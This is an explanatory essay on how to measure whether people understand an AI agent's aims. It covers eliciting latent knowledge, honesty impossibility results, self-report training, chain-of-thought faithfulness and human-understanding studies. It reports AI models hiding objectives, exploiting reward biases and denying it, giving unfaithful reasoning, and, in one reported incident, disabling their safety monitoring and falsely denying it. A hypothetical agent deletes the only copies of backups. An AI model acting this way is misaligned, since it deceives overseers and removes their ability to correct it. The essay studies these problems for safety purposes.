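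They also trained a probe, a small separate classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it works), to reconstruct the grid as the model represented it. The probe labelled roughly 70 per cent of cells correctly and placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the reconstructed one. Many of the model's mistakes therefore look like sensible moves based on an inaccurate picture of the grid, although someone observing only its behaviour might have taken them as evidence of a different goal.

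The probe is useful, but it falls well short of identifying a model's aim directly. It recovered where the model placed the goal square, and the researchers knew to look for that square because they had assigned it. It is also unclear whether the model uses what the probe detects to choose its moves, since editing the activations changed those moves only when the researchers edited every layer at once.

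The blurry map is an instance of a general problem. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its model of the world from behaviour alone, because many pairings of the two fit the same behaviour. The storage agent may delete last spring's backups because its goal gives no weight to losing them, or because it has exactly the goal its developers intended but wrongly believes that a second provider holds copies. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers objectives from actions, have long known that several objectives can explain the same actions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) extend the analysis to agents whose model of the world is also unknown, and ask what range of actions to expect from them.

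Experiments can remove some of the ambiguity. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes how psychologists test whether a rat is pursuing a goal or following a habit. They move the water in a maze and see whether the rat still runs to the old spot. A developer could likewise make storage free for a week and see whether the agent keeps deleting files.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind suggest similar tests for deception in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025). A dog that whines to go out and then plays in the garden may be misleading its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. One could check whether it gives up when the owner is plainly sceptical. But the researchers think the beliefs and goals of current language models may be underdetermined. Models readily play roles, and a prompt meant to make a model lie sometimes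 seems to change what it believes instead. An agent might also recognise the test and behave well until it is over.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that there is an objective answer to what a system is trying to do. A mouse in a maze may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it may or may not settle for cheese that it could only eat tomorrow. One can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and they argue that neither behaviour nor probes can settle which description is right.

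They are probably right about the cheese, but an understanding penalty doesn't need the most precise possible description of an agent's aim. The supervisor needs to know whether the agent would delete the only copy of the audit records, and that question has an answer however one describes the aim. Developers could answer many such questions by testing the agent on dummy files, but they can't safely test the most important ones, such as what the agent would do if nobody could stop it. It would be much easier if they could ask the agent and rely on its reply.

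### Eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, including things its questioners can't check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), introduced the problem using the example of the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the building's locks and other devices. Part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted footage looks best to people.

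Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture in front of the camera. Nobody watching would notice, but the predictor could hardly predict the footage correctly without representing the trick somewhere in its computations.

The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "is the diamond still in the room?". They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. This training could produce either of two reporters:

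- The direct translator finds what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

The translator and the simulator give the same answers on every training case, so they get the same score. They differ only when a theft is too clever for people to spot. The translator then reports that the diamond is gone, and the simulator reports that it is safe. If the people labelling the training cases make mistakes, the simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

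Christiano and colleagues chose the diamond because questions about it are straightforward, and they avoided questions about what an AI system is trying to do. The understanding penalty requires answers to both kinds of question. Whether the storage agent has deleted the only copy of a file is much like the question about the diamond. The agent's aim is harder to establish, because developers have no set of easy cases in which they already know a trained network's true aim.

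### The impossibility argument

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the two reporters into a theorem. They describe the agent and its surroundings with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which. Let $Y$ be the fact in question, $o$ what the agent observes, $D$ its answer, and $P_A$ the probabilities in the agent's own model of the world. Then

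$$\begin{aligned}\text{a truthful answer is}\quad & D=Y\\ \text{an honest answer is}\quad & D=\arg\max_y P_A(Y=y\mid o)\end{aligned}$$

An honest answer is the agent's best guess, which may be wrong. A football referee who repeats a linesman's mistaken call in good faith is honest but not truthful.

Several of their assumptions make things easier for the developers. The agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so a question means the same to both. The agent is never mistaken about what it directly observes. It is also "robustly capable", meaning it behaves optimally in every situation covered by its training. But the training objective can depend only on what the developers observe, which includes the answer $D$ but not the agent's beliefs $P_A$. No reward based on behaviour can therefore directly distinguish an honest agent from one that gives the same answers without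 believing them.

Developers can instead reward true answers, which also makes the agent honest if the evaluator is reliable. An agent rewarded only for true answers does best by giving the answer it thinks most likely. If the agent is capable enough, its honest answers are also true whenever its observations settle $Y$, meaning that a perfect model of the world would give the true value a probability of 1. By an earlier theorem of Richens and Everitt, an agent whose performance is within $\delta$ of optimal must have a model whose errors are at most some multiple of $\delta$. If $\delta$ is small enough, the error in the agent's probability for $Y$ is below one half, so the true value is its best guess.

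But real evaluators make mistakes, especially if they see only part of what happened. Let $G$ be the answer the evaluator thinks is correct. Training then rewards $D=G$, whatever $Y$ is. Suppose that after each of 1,000 clean-ups, the storage agent has to say whether the company lost anything it needed, and the supervisor marks its answers. She is wrong 50 times, always because she forgets about backups more than a year old. An honest agent scores 950, while one that says what she will believe scores 1,000. If her 50 mistakes were random, the agent couldn't predict them and would have no better strategy than honesty. Friedl and colleagues prove in general that if the evaluator makes mistakes the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is dishonest.

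Using only cases that the supervisor marks correctly does not solve this. Both agents then score 1,000, so a training method that is indifferent between equally successful agents could produce either. If the supervisor would be wrong in any situation outside the training set, the agent that says what she believes will give a false answer there. This is a case of goal misgeneralisation, where an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one its developers meant to train. Even perfect marking therefore cannot guarantee that such a training method produces an honest agent, which completes the impossibility result.

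Friedl and colleagues' result is about what can be guaranteed, and they don't estimate how likely the dishonest outcome is. Real training is biased towards some networks over others with the same score, but nobody knows whether that bias favours the honest reporter. The result also doesn't cover methods that judge an agent by its internal states as well as its behaviour.

Their theorems on capable agents also assume that an agent's answer affects only its reward. The storage agent's report breaks that assumption, because the supervisor uses it to decide whether to let the agent continue. This weakens the reassuring part of the argument, that honest answers turn out to be true, more than it weakens the final result, which doesn't depend on the assumption.

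Predictable mistakes are probably the more serious threat to an understanding penalty. Friedl and colleagues consider questions about the agent's surroundings, but the reasoning seems to extend to questions about its aim. People's mistakes about that are rarely random, because they tend to assume that the system has the goal they gave it, and few mistakes would be easier to learn.

### Attempts to rule out the human simulator

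Christiano and colleagues looked for training methods that would favour the direct translator, and rejected each one once they could describe a plausible case where it produced the simulator instead. They began with better training data. If one person operates the vault, tries to fool the others and then labels the footage, the labels will be correct even when onlookers are wrong. Training on these labels would penalise a simulator that copied a casual onlooker, but not one that copied an onlooker thorough enough to check for every trick a person could think of. That simulator would still miss tricks that depend on physics nobody understands.

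AI assistants could teach people that physics, but training an assistant to explain everything the predictor knows may take far more computing power than training the predictor did. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the footage, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber. Someone would then have to work out how to translate it, which was the original problem.

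The other approach keeps the data and adds a term to the training objective that makes the simulator score worse. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later held a contest for such ideas, received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. The table includes ideas from the 2021 report and ARC's *ELK prize results*.

| What training penalises | Why this might favour the translator | How the simulator could still win |
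|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | Translating from a very large predictor may be more complicated still |
| Computing time | The simulator has to reason its way to each answer, while the translator looks it up | Human reasoning may be cheap to imitate on the training questions |
| Use of late stages in the predictor's computation | The simulator needs the finished footage | It may be clear early on that people will be fooled, before it is clear whether a theft will happen |
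| Giving the same answer whenever the footage is the same | The translator's answers also depend on hidden facts | The simulator can vary its answers at random |
| Answers that are no use to a second AI system | True answers carry useful information | The simulator can hide a code in its wording, or in answers nobody can check |
| Sudden changes in answers after small internal changes | The simulator's answer flips once a trick is just too quick to see | The predictor may store facts so that a tiny change reverses their meaning |
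| Inconsistency between cases | The simulator treats each case separately | A more elaborate simulator can plan answers that look consistent |

ARC was most hopeful about penalising computing time, particularly alongside a check for consistency, since a simulator that must keep thousands of answers consistent may need more computation than a translator. All these failures are thought experiments, and they show that none of the methods is safe in the worst case. ARC set itself that standard because it wanted methods that would still work on systems much more capable than people. A method that fails it might still work well on the models that companies train today.

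### Training models to report on themselves

In experiments on language models, researchers supply the missing answer themselves by giving a model a hidden aim. They then know what an honest reply would be, and can test whether training can make the model admit to that aim.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, did this by training GPT-4.1 on only 770 short exchanges. In each, the model answered a school-level question, wrongly half the time, and then said honestly whether its answer had been true. They tested it on four long tasks in which its instructions contained a hidden objective and an order to keep it secret. In one, the model had to book travel for conference visitors using only American Airlines, despite the far higher price. The researchers then questioned it and measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives it admitted with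 the share of its admissions that were correct. Training raised the score from 0 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Further questions recovered between 28 and 100 per cent of the objectives' details, depending on the task, compared with none before training.

Training the model to admit mistakes about school subjects also led it to admit hidden objectives. But it still pursued those objectives as successfully as before and evaded monitoring just as often. The objective was also written in its instructions, so the model only had to repeat something it could read.

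Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, came closer to testing whether a model can report an aim it acquired in training. They used a version of the model Llama-3.3-70B that earlier researchers had trained to exploit a set of invented biases in its reward, such as a preference for answers that mention countries' populations, and to deny doing so. Dietz and colleagues added a small set of extra weights that stay off while the model answers. Switched on afterwards, they turn it into an "honest persona" that reviews the answer. Half the test answers exploited a bias and half were clean:

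| Reviewer | Exploiting answers reported | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model without the extra weights | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary copy of Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with the honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The ordinary copy saw the same text but had never learned the biases, so the large gap between it and the honest persona is good evidence that the persona used knowledge an outsider lacks. Some of the persona's reviews named the particular bias. A version trained on no examples of reward exploitation did almost as well, at 96.3 per cent. But the researchers trained each version only once and reported the best of several ways of prompting it.

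It is less clear that the persona had access to the model's reasons for giving a particular answer. In the best versions, the extra weights were also active while the persona reread the answer, so it was no longer working from the model's original activations. Versions that preserved those activations were less accurate overall, at 85 to 87 per cent compared with 96. The persona may mostly have drawn on what the model had learned to do in general, which would still help someone establish the model's aim.

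OpenAI has tried a related method called confessions. According to Dietz and colleagues' description of this work (Joglekar et al., 2025), the model writes a separate confession after its main answer and receives a reward for honesty that doesn't depend on the answer's score. The confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour. Separating the rewards is sensible because confessing doesn't lower the model's reward for the task. But the method still needs an evaluator who can tell whether a confession is honest, and a model could still learn to confess only to what that evaluator would find.

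These results are consistent with the impossibility theorem, which allows honesty to generalise but doesn't guarantee it. They suggest that it sometimes does, at least from planted mistakes to planted aims, but researchers can't run the same check on aims that weren't planted.

### Whether stated reasoning matches what drives an answer

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If that text showed what drives their behaviour, developers could look for a model's aim there. Researchers usually test whether it does by adding a hint to a question and, if the model's answer changes, checking whether its use of the hint appears in the chain of thought.

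Models vary widely in how often their reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed their answer. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for one model to 89.9 per cent for another. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues had found 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Young's models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency least often, at 35.5 per cent. A rougher keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so a supervisor who reads only the answers would miss most of them. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the exact percentages depend on the scoring method.

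Most of these tests leave out files and messages, where agents get much of their information. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models clues to a user's preferences, either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool. For example, a model might have to comment on a county vote about resettling refugees after seeing either a summary of the user's politics or only the emails that revealed them. The researchers counted how often a model that followed the preference also wrote that it was tailoring its answer.

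Every model stated this less often when the clue came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points, and also when it had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap. The study measured whether the reasoning mentioned a decision to tailor the answer, not whether that reasoning caused the answer. Still, the storage agent learns almost everything through tools, so its supervisor would be relying on reasoning in the setting where these models mentioned such decisions less often.

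A chain of thought may be informative even if it is incomplete. Smith and colleagues consider it a sound basis for labelling deception in current models, though perhaps not in future ones. An incident at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how much can remain unclear. The company disclosed that two of its agents had weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs, and that one then falsely denied it to the person it was working for. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and taken routine instructions as permission to weaken them.

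OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence. But The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had no "satisfying explanation" and had not determined whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring. The company's investigation was enough to correct the false denial about the agent's method, but anyone scoring the user's beliefs about the agent's aim would still have had no known correct answer to compare them with.

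## Measuring what people have understood

Even if developers could settle what the storage agent is really trying to do, they would still have to find out what its supervisor believes about it. They could ask her what she believes, ask how well she feels she understands the agent, have her predict what it will do in new cases, or have a model estimate her beliefs without asking her anything. These measures can give very different results for the same person. Suppose she has just read that the bill fell by 40 per cent, and that the agent would in fact delete the only copy of a file to save money:

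| Measure | Question | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs | How likely is the agent to delete the only copy of something? | 5 per cent | Belief error of 3.0 |
| Felt understanding | How well do you understand what the agent does, from 1 to 7? | 6 | Close to the maximum |
| Prediction | The audit records are the largest files left and have no second copy. Will the agent delete them next month? | No | Wrong, if the agent deletes dummy records in a test |
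| A model's estimate | None; the model reads the same report and guesses her answer to the question about only copies | 40 per cent | Belief error of 0.9 |

Her stated belief and her prediction show the mistake, but her rating does not, and the model's estimate greatly understates it.

### Stated beliefs

Asking people what they believe is the measure closest to the definition of belief error. Developers can mark the answers right or wrong, or apply the logarithmic penalty if people give probabilities. Either way, developers need to know the correct answers, and they usually don't for questions about an AI system's aims.

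Asking about a belief can also change it. When someone asks the supervisor whether the agent would delete the only copy of some data, the possibility may occur to her for the first time, and her answer then won't reflect what she believed while she was approving its work. She can also repeat a phrase from the agent's report without knowing what follows from it. The answer "It removes stale snapshots" would be marked correct even if she didn't know that a snapshot is a backup.

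Open questions hint less at the right answer but are harder to score. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed each of 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. Participants described in their own words how they thought the ranking worked, and two researchers scored every description from 0 (no match with the real rule) to 3 (a complete match). The two researchers' scores agreed well, but scoring by hand would be far too slow for training. Most participants had some other rule in mind for every algorithm except the one that ranked posts by likes.

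### Felt understanding

It is much easier to ask people how well they understand something, but they are bad at judging this. Psychologists call one form of this problem the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original experiments, in which Rozenblit and Keil had people rate their understanding of 48 things such as zips and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these things work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

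*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. The storage supervisor can start the agent, read its report and approve the next run, and this may well feel like understanding it. In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) tested whether being in charge strengthens this illusion. Across three studies with 607 people in total, power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on the illusion.

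Explanations from AI systems can make people feel they understand more, whether or not their understanding improves. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 participants looked at charts meant to explain an AI system's decisions, with and without a language model's commentary. The commentary raised perceived understanding by an estimated 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26, but neither figure measures whether participants understood the system better.

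Experiments that also measure performance often find a gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), accuracy on a prediction task was 35.8 per cent without any explanatory material and 39.2 per cent with a language model's explanation and the data it described, but the difference was not significant. Mean confidence rose from 3.33 to 3.92, and on wrong predictions it rose from 3.46 to 3.90. Most of the increase came from the data, and the written explanation added nothing significant. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction, then saw an explanation of it. Adding the explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

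This doesn't happen every time. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared two kinds of explanation with none, and average confidence stayed between 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale. So a high rating from the supervisor could mean that she understands the agent, that its report reads well, or that she is a confident person. The rating would be a poor basis for a penalty because developers can't tell which of these it reflects.

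### When explanations make people accept wrong answers

A confident supervisor does most harm when she approves something she should have stopped. Researchers call this overreliance, meaning that people accept a system's output when it is wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied it among people who could follow an explanation but not check the answer. They gave secondary-school graduates problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, of which four were wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

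| What participants saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

(Half the answers were wrong, so the rates for wrong answers can be calculated from the other two columns.) Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The evidence for this is weaker than they suggest, because the full reasoning led to the same overall accuracy. Each group also judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of five percentage points is about five judgements.

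Still, the two formats would affect the storage supervisor quite differently. The full reasoning mainly made people accept more answers, right or wrong. That is fine if the agent's plans are nearly always good, but the supervisor is there for when they aren't. Only the two-sided arguments noticeably reduced the acceptance of wrong answers. Participants were again poor judges of what helped them. They rated the full reasoning and its summary as the least helpful formats for understanding how the model had reached its answer, even though the full reasoning tied for the best accuracy.

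### Predicting what the system will do

A supervisor who understands the agent should be able to predict what it will do next. Simulatability is how well someone can predict a system's output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation, and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with its output and explanation, and predict what the system would do if the input were different. For example, the storage supervisor might read why the agent deleted last spring's backups, then predict whether it would have deleted them if the finance team had opened them that week.

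Developers can use this measure without knowing the agent's true aim. They can change the input, run the agent and check whether the supervisor predicted its behaviour correctly. She also can't easily fake a correct prediction by repeating phrases. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), Chromik and colleagues found that people who had seen an AI system's explanations felt they understood it but predicted its decisions poorly in new cases.

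In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found much the same with a language model. Their 28 participants saw a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, together with GPT-4's answer. They then predicted its answer to a variant, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. When they also saw GPT-4's explanation, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, which is about 14 more correct guesses in 700.

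Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the variant. In other cases they misled people. One explanation compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly inferred from this that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people anticipate the model, but the improvement in accuracy is very small compared with the rise in confidence.

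Results are better when other models do the predicting. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make decisions about patients, employees, bank customers and moral dilemmas, and explain them. Five other models then predicted each model's decisions in similar cases, with and without the explanation. The researchers scored the explanations by the share of avoidable errors that they removed:

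$$\text{gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

$A$ is the predictors' accuracy. If an explanation raises it from 80 to 86 per cent, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30 per cent. Comparing with $A_{\text{without}}$ matters because people and models can predict a lot without any explanation, and an agent shouldn't get credit for that.

The gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent across the 18 models. A model's own explanation was also slightly more useful, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, than one written by a different model that had made the same decision. This suggests that a model's explanations draw on some information about the model that outsiders lack. But about 6 to 15 per cent of explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women. Its explanation was that it avoids intervening when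 the numbers are equal, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

A supervisor who relied on that explanation would be wrong in exactly the case where the model's real criterion mattered. Because the gain is an average, a model can score well even if some of its explanations are of this kind. Mayne and colleagues also point out that their models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, but the storage agent does have one.

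Even direct access to a model's internal activations may not help predict its behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI investigator look for odd behaviour in real conversations and test possible causes by editing the prompt. For instance, when the model Gemma explained a piece of code, it misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the investigator renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers then asked a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether edits like this would change Gemma's behaviour. Claude did no better with any of three tools for reading activations than with the conversation alone. The tools often detected both the cause and the behaviour, but the descriptions from one of them, which puts activations into words, included the causal link between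 the two for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed Gemma's behaviour.

People can predict a system's behaviour well for the wrong reasons, which matters particularly when testing their beliefs about its aim. Many of Popowski and colleagues' participants used a rule quite different from the algorithm's real one, with varying success. On average, accuracy rose with the quality of their descriptions of the rule, reaching 97.5 per cent for those who had it exactly right. But if the storage supervisor thinks the agent "clears out old stuff", she will correctly predict nearly every deletion until the largest files are new. Whoever designs the test therefore has to think of other aims the agent might have, then choose cases where those aims and the one she believes in would lead to different behaviour.

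### Using a model in place of a person

For training, developers could use a language model as the observer model. It would stand in for the supervisor, reading the agent's report and answering the questions as she would.

Hong and Roth's data show how inaccurate such a stand-in can be. Their model judges made the same yes-or-no predictions as people only about 60 per cent of the time, when chance would give roughly 50. Explanations also improved the judges' accuracy far more than people's, by an average of about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one, compared with 2 for people. The comparison is loose because the judges' averages covered three models' explanations, while the people saw only GPT-4's. The judges could apparently also decline to guess, which would have lowered their scores before they saw an explanation. Even so, a developer who had used either judge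 to decide whether GPT-4's explanations inform people would have been far too optimistic.

Other comparisons between simulated and real people suggest why. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more alike, gave more information up front, objected less when something went wrong and often rated the agent more favourably. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) found that models told to play schoolchildren easily answered questions that real pupils struggle with. Models also remember more than people do. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), a model came closer to human performance when it had to fit what it had read into four memory slots, but its detailed pattern of errors still differed from people's.

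Most of these errors would favour the agent. A stand-in that knows what a snapshot is, remembers everything it has read and never skims would record a low belief error for a report that baffles the real supervisor. It would also probably describe a typical supervisor rather than this one. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) reports that most attempts to simulate people aim at general behaviour, and cites a case where GPT-4 failed to reproduce one person's questionnaire answers from an extensive biography. A stand-in may still be useful for discarding terrible explanations cheaply, provided developers regularly check it against real people's answers.

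### Explanation as the smallest correction

All these measures score an explanation after someone has given it. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, worked out how an AI system could choose one beforehand. The system has a model of its task, which includes the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, does and costs. The person has a different model, $\mathcal M^H$, in which the system's plan may look foolish. An explanation $\mathcal E$ is a set of true corrections to the person's model. The best one is the smallest set that makes the plan look optimal:

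$$\min_{\mathcal E}\,|\mathcal E|\quad\text{such that}\quad C(\pi^*,\mathcal M^H+\mathcal E)=C^*(\mathcal M^H+\mathcal E)$$

The left side of the condition is the cost of the system's plan $\pi^*$ in the corrected model, and the right side is the lowest cost of any plan in that model.

Their example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Its plan is to pick up a block, tuck its arm, move, and put the block down. Someone who knows none of this will wonder why it tucks its arm. Telling her that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to make sense of the plan. She still doesn't know that moving also requires a lowered torso, or that tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. If she later learns only that the torso must be down, she will expect a separate crouching step, and the plan will look wrong again.

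Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a second, usually longer explanation, which keeps the plan optimal whatever further true corrections the person learns. Both kinds can be much shorter than a full list of differences. In block-stacking problems where the two models differed in ten ways, the smallest explanation had two or three corrections and the second kind had three to five. But finding them can be slow. For one problem, the search for the smallest explanation took 18 seconds when the models differed in three ways and nearly two hours when they differed in ten.

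The method works badly for the storage supervisor. Suppose she wrongly thinks that duplicates take up most of the space, that a second provider holds copies of the backups, and that the agent would never delete the only copy of anything. The agent needs to correct only the first belief. Once she knows that backups take up most of the space, deleting them is the best plan in her model, because she still thinks copies exist. This explanation is true, and perfect by the formula, but it leaves her as wrong about the agent's aim as before.

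The more durable explanation does better here. The plan would stop making sense to her if she discovered that there was no second provider, so the agent would also have to tell her that it gives no weight to losing the only copy of something. But even this explanation covers only what matters to the present plan. If the backups have no deletion alarm, for example, she won't learn whether the agent would switch off one that got in its way.

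The method also requires the system to know what the person believes, which is again hard to measure. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) criticises the assumption that the system has this knowledge, and uses a language model to infer the disagreement from the person's question. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that either side should be able to correct the other, because neither starts with a complete model. That seems sensible, since the supervisor may be the one who has heard that the second provider went bankrupt.

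### How mistaken beliefs affect feedback

A supervisor's false beliefs can also affect what the agent learns from her. Methods that infer people's goals from their feedback usually assume that people and the system agree about how the world works. Shaheen, West and Zhang ran a randomised trial with 211 people, most of them students, to test what happens when they don't (*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, 2026).

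Participants helped plan a route for Elfie, an elf who had to cross a grid full of holes to reach a cookie. Everyone had the same goal, but each person saw either grassy or icy ground. The researchers then told some participants, chosen at random, that the ground was stable and the edges of the holes were safe, and told the rest that it was extremely slippery and sloped towards the holes. Participants never saw Elfie walk the route, so they couldn't find out what the ground was really like. They rated how likely she was to slip on a path beside the holes. They then gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging a route into a better shape, and placing obstacles that made Elfie stop and plan again.

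The warning made people think a slip was more likely, and those who thought so steered Elfie further from the edges. Shaheen and colleagues estimated that the instructions, by changing people's beliefs, changed feedback by 0.59 on a standardised scale when the pictures showed grass and by 0.33 when they showed ice. Both 95 per cent confidence intervals excluded zero, and the researchers detected no difference between the three kinds of feedback.

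The instructions also affected feedback in ways that the belief ratings didn't capture, by 0.48 with grass and 0.66 with ice. Perhaps a single rating was too crude a measure of belief, or perhaps some people took the warning as a hint about what the researchers wanted. The researchers randomised the instructions but not the beliefs, so the evidence that beliefs caused the change is weaker than the evidence that the instructions did. It would be surprising if beliefs played no part, though, since people who think the edge is deadly have good reason to avoid it.

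The same thing could easily happen with the storage agent. If the supervisor approves the deletion because she thinks copies exist elsewhere, a system that learns from her approval may infer that she doesn't mind losing backups. Its aim would then be worse, even though her own goal never changed. Letting her correct or stop the agent instead of approving its actions wouldn't solve this, because a person who is wrong about what the agent is doing will also stop it at the wrong times.

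### Whose understanding, and how much

Different people need to understand different things. *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2019) cites work that divides audiences into regular users, expert users and external entities. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) notes that a doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a patient than to colleagues. The storage company's customers need to know whether their records still exist. An auditor needs to know which files the agent deleted and under what rule, and the supervisor needs to know what the agent would do next month. The public may only need to know that companies let software make such decisions.

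Averaging everyone's errors together would be a mistake. If the supervisor's belief error is 3.0 and 99 colleagues who never deal with the agent happen to be right about it, the average is only 0.03. It makes more sense to score the people who can stop the agent separately from the people who would bear the loss, and to ask each group questions suited to it.

Those questions also determine how much detail is enough. The supervisor doesn't need to know how the agent's software compares two files. Encouragingly, Popowski and colleagues found that people correctly predicted an algorithm's choices 85 per cent of the time when its ranking rested on a familiar concept, the concept formed a single idea, and the algorithm applied it much as a person would. Otherwise, they were right only 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A language model's ranking of posts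 by writing quality met all three conditions despite the model's internal complexity. Ranking posts by the share of their punctuation that was commas is a much simpler calculation, but it didn't meet all three because hardly anyone thinks about commas when reading a post.

Some methods don't match any concept people have. Suppose the agent chooses files by scoring three million of them on hundreds of features, and the supervisor has an hour to review its choices. No explanation will tell her in that time why it chose each file. If her belief error is the same after every possible explanation, the penalty is the same too, so the agent has no reason to prefer a good explanation to a bad one.

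The penalty can still affect which method the agent uses. If the complicated method saves 70 and leaves a belief error of 1, while removing duplicates saves 60 and leaves none, the agent scores higher by removing duplicates whenever $\lambda$ exceeds 10. For file storage, the lost savings matter little. But a hospital might reasonably refuse to replace its best scan reader with a less accurate one just because doctors can understand how the alternative works.

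When the complicated method is worth keeping, people can learn its limits instead of how it works. The company could block the agent from deleting any file until a separate program has restored a second copy. The supervisor still couldn't say why the agent picked a particular file, but she could correctly predict that it won't delete the only copy of the audit records, and an engineer could test the block. The company could also hold deleted files for 30 days, so that an auditor has time to examine deletions the supervisor had only an hour to approve.

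## Training a language model to reduce its listener's false beliefs

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues have come closest so far to training a language model with an understanding penalty. In *Evaluating and Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), they had one model talk to another in an experiment about selling a house, estimated how wrong the listener's beliefs were before and after, and trained the speaker to reduce that error.

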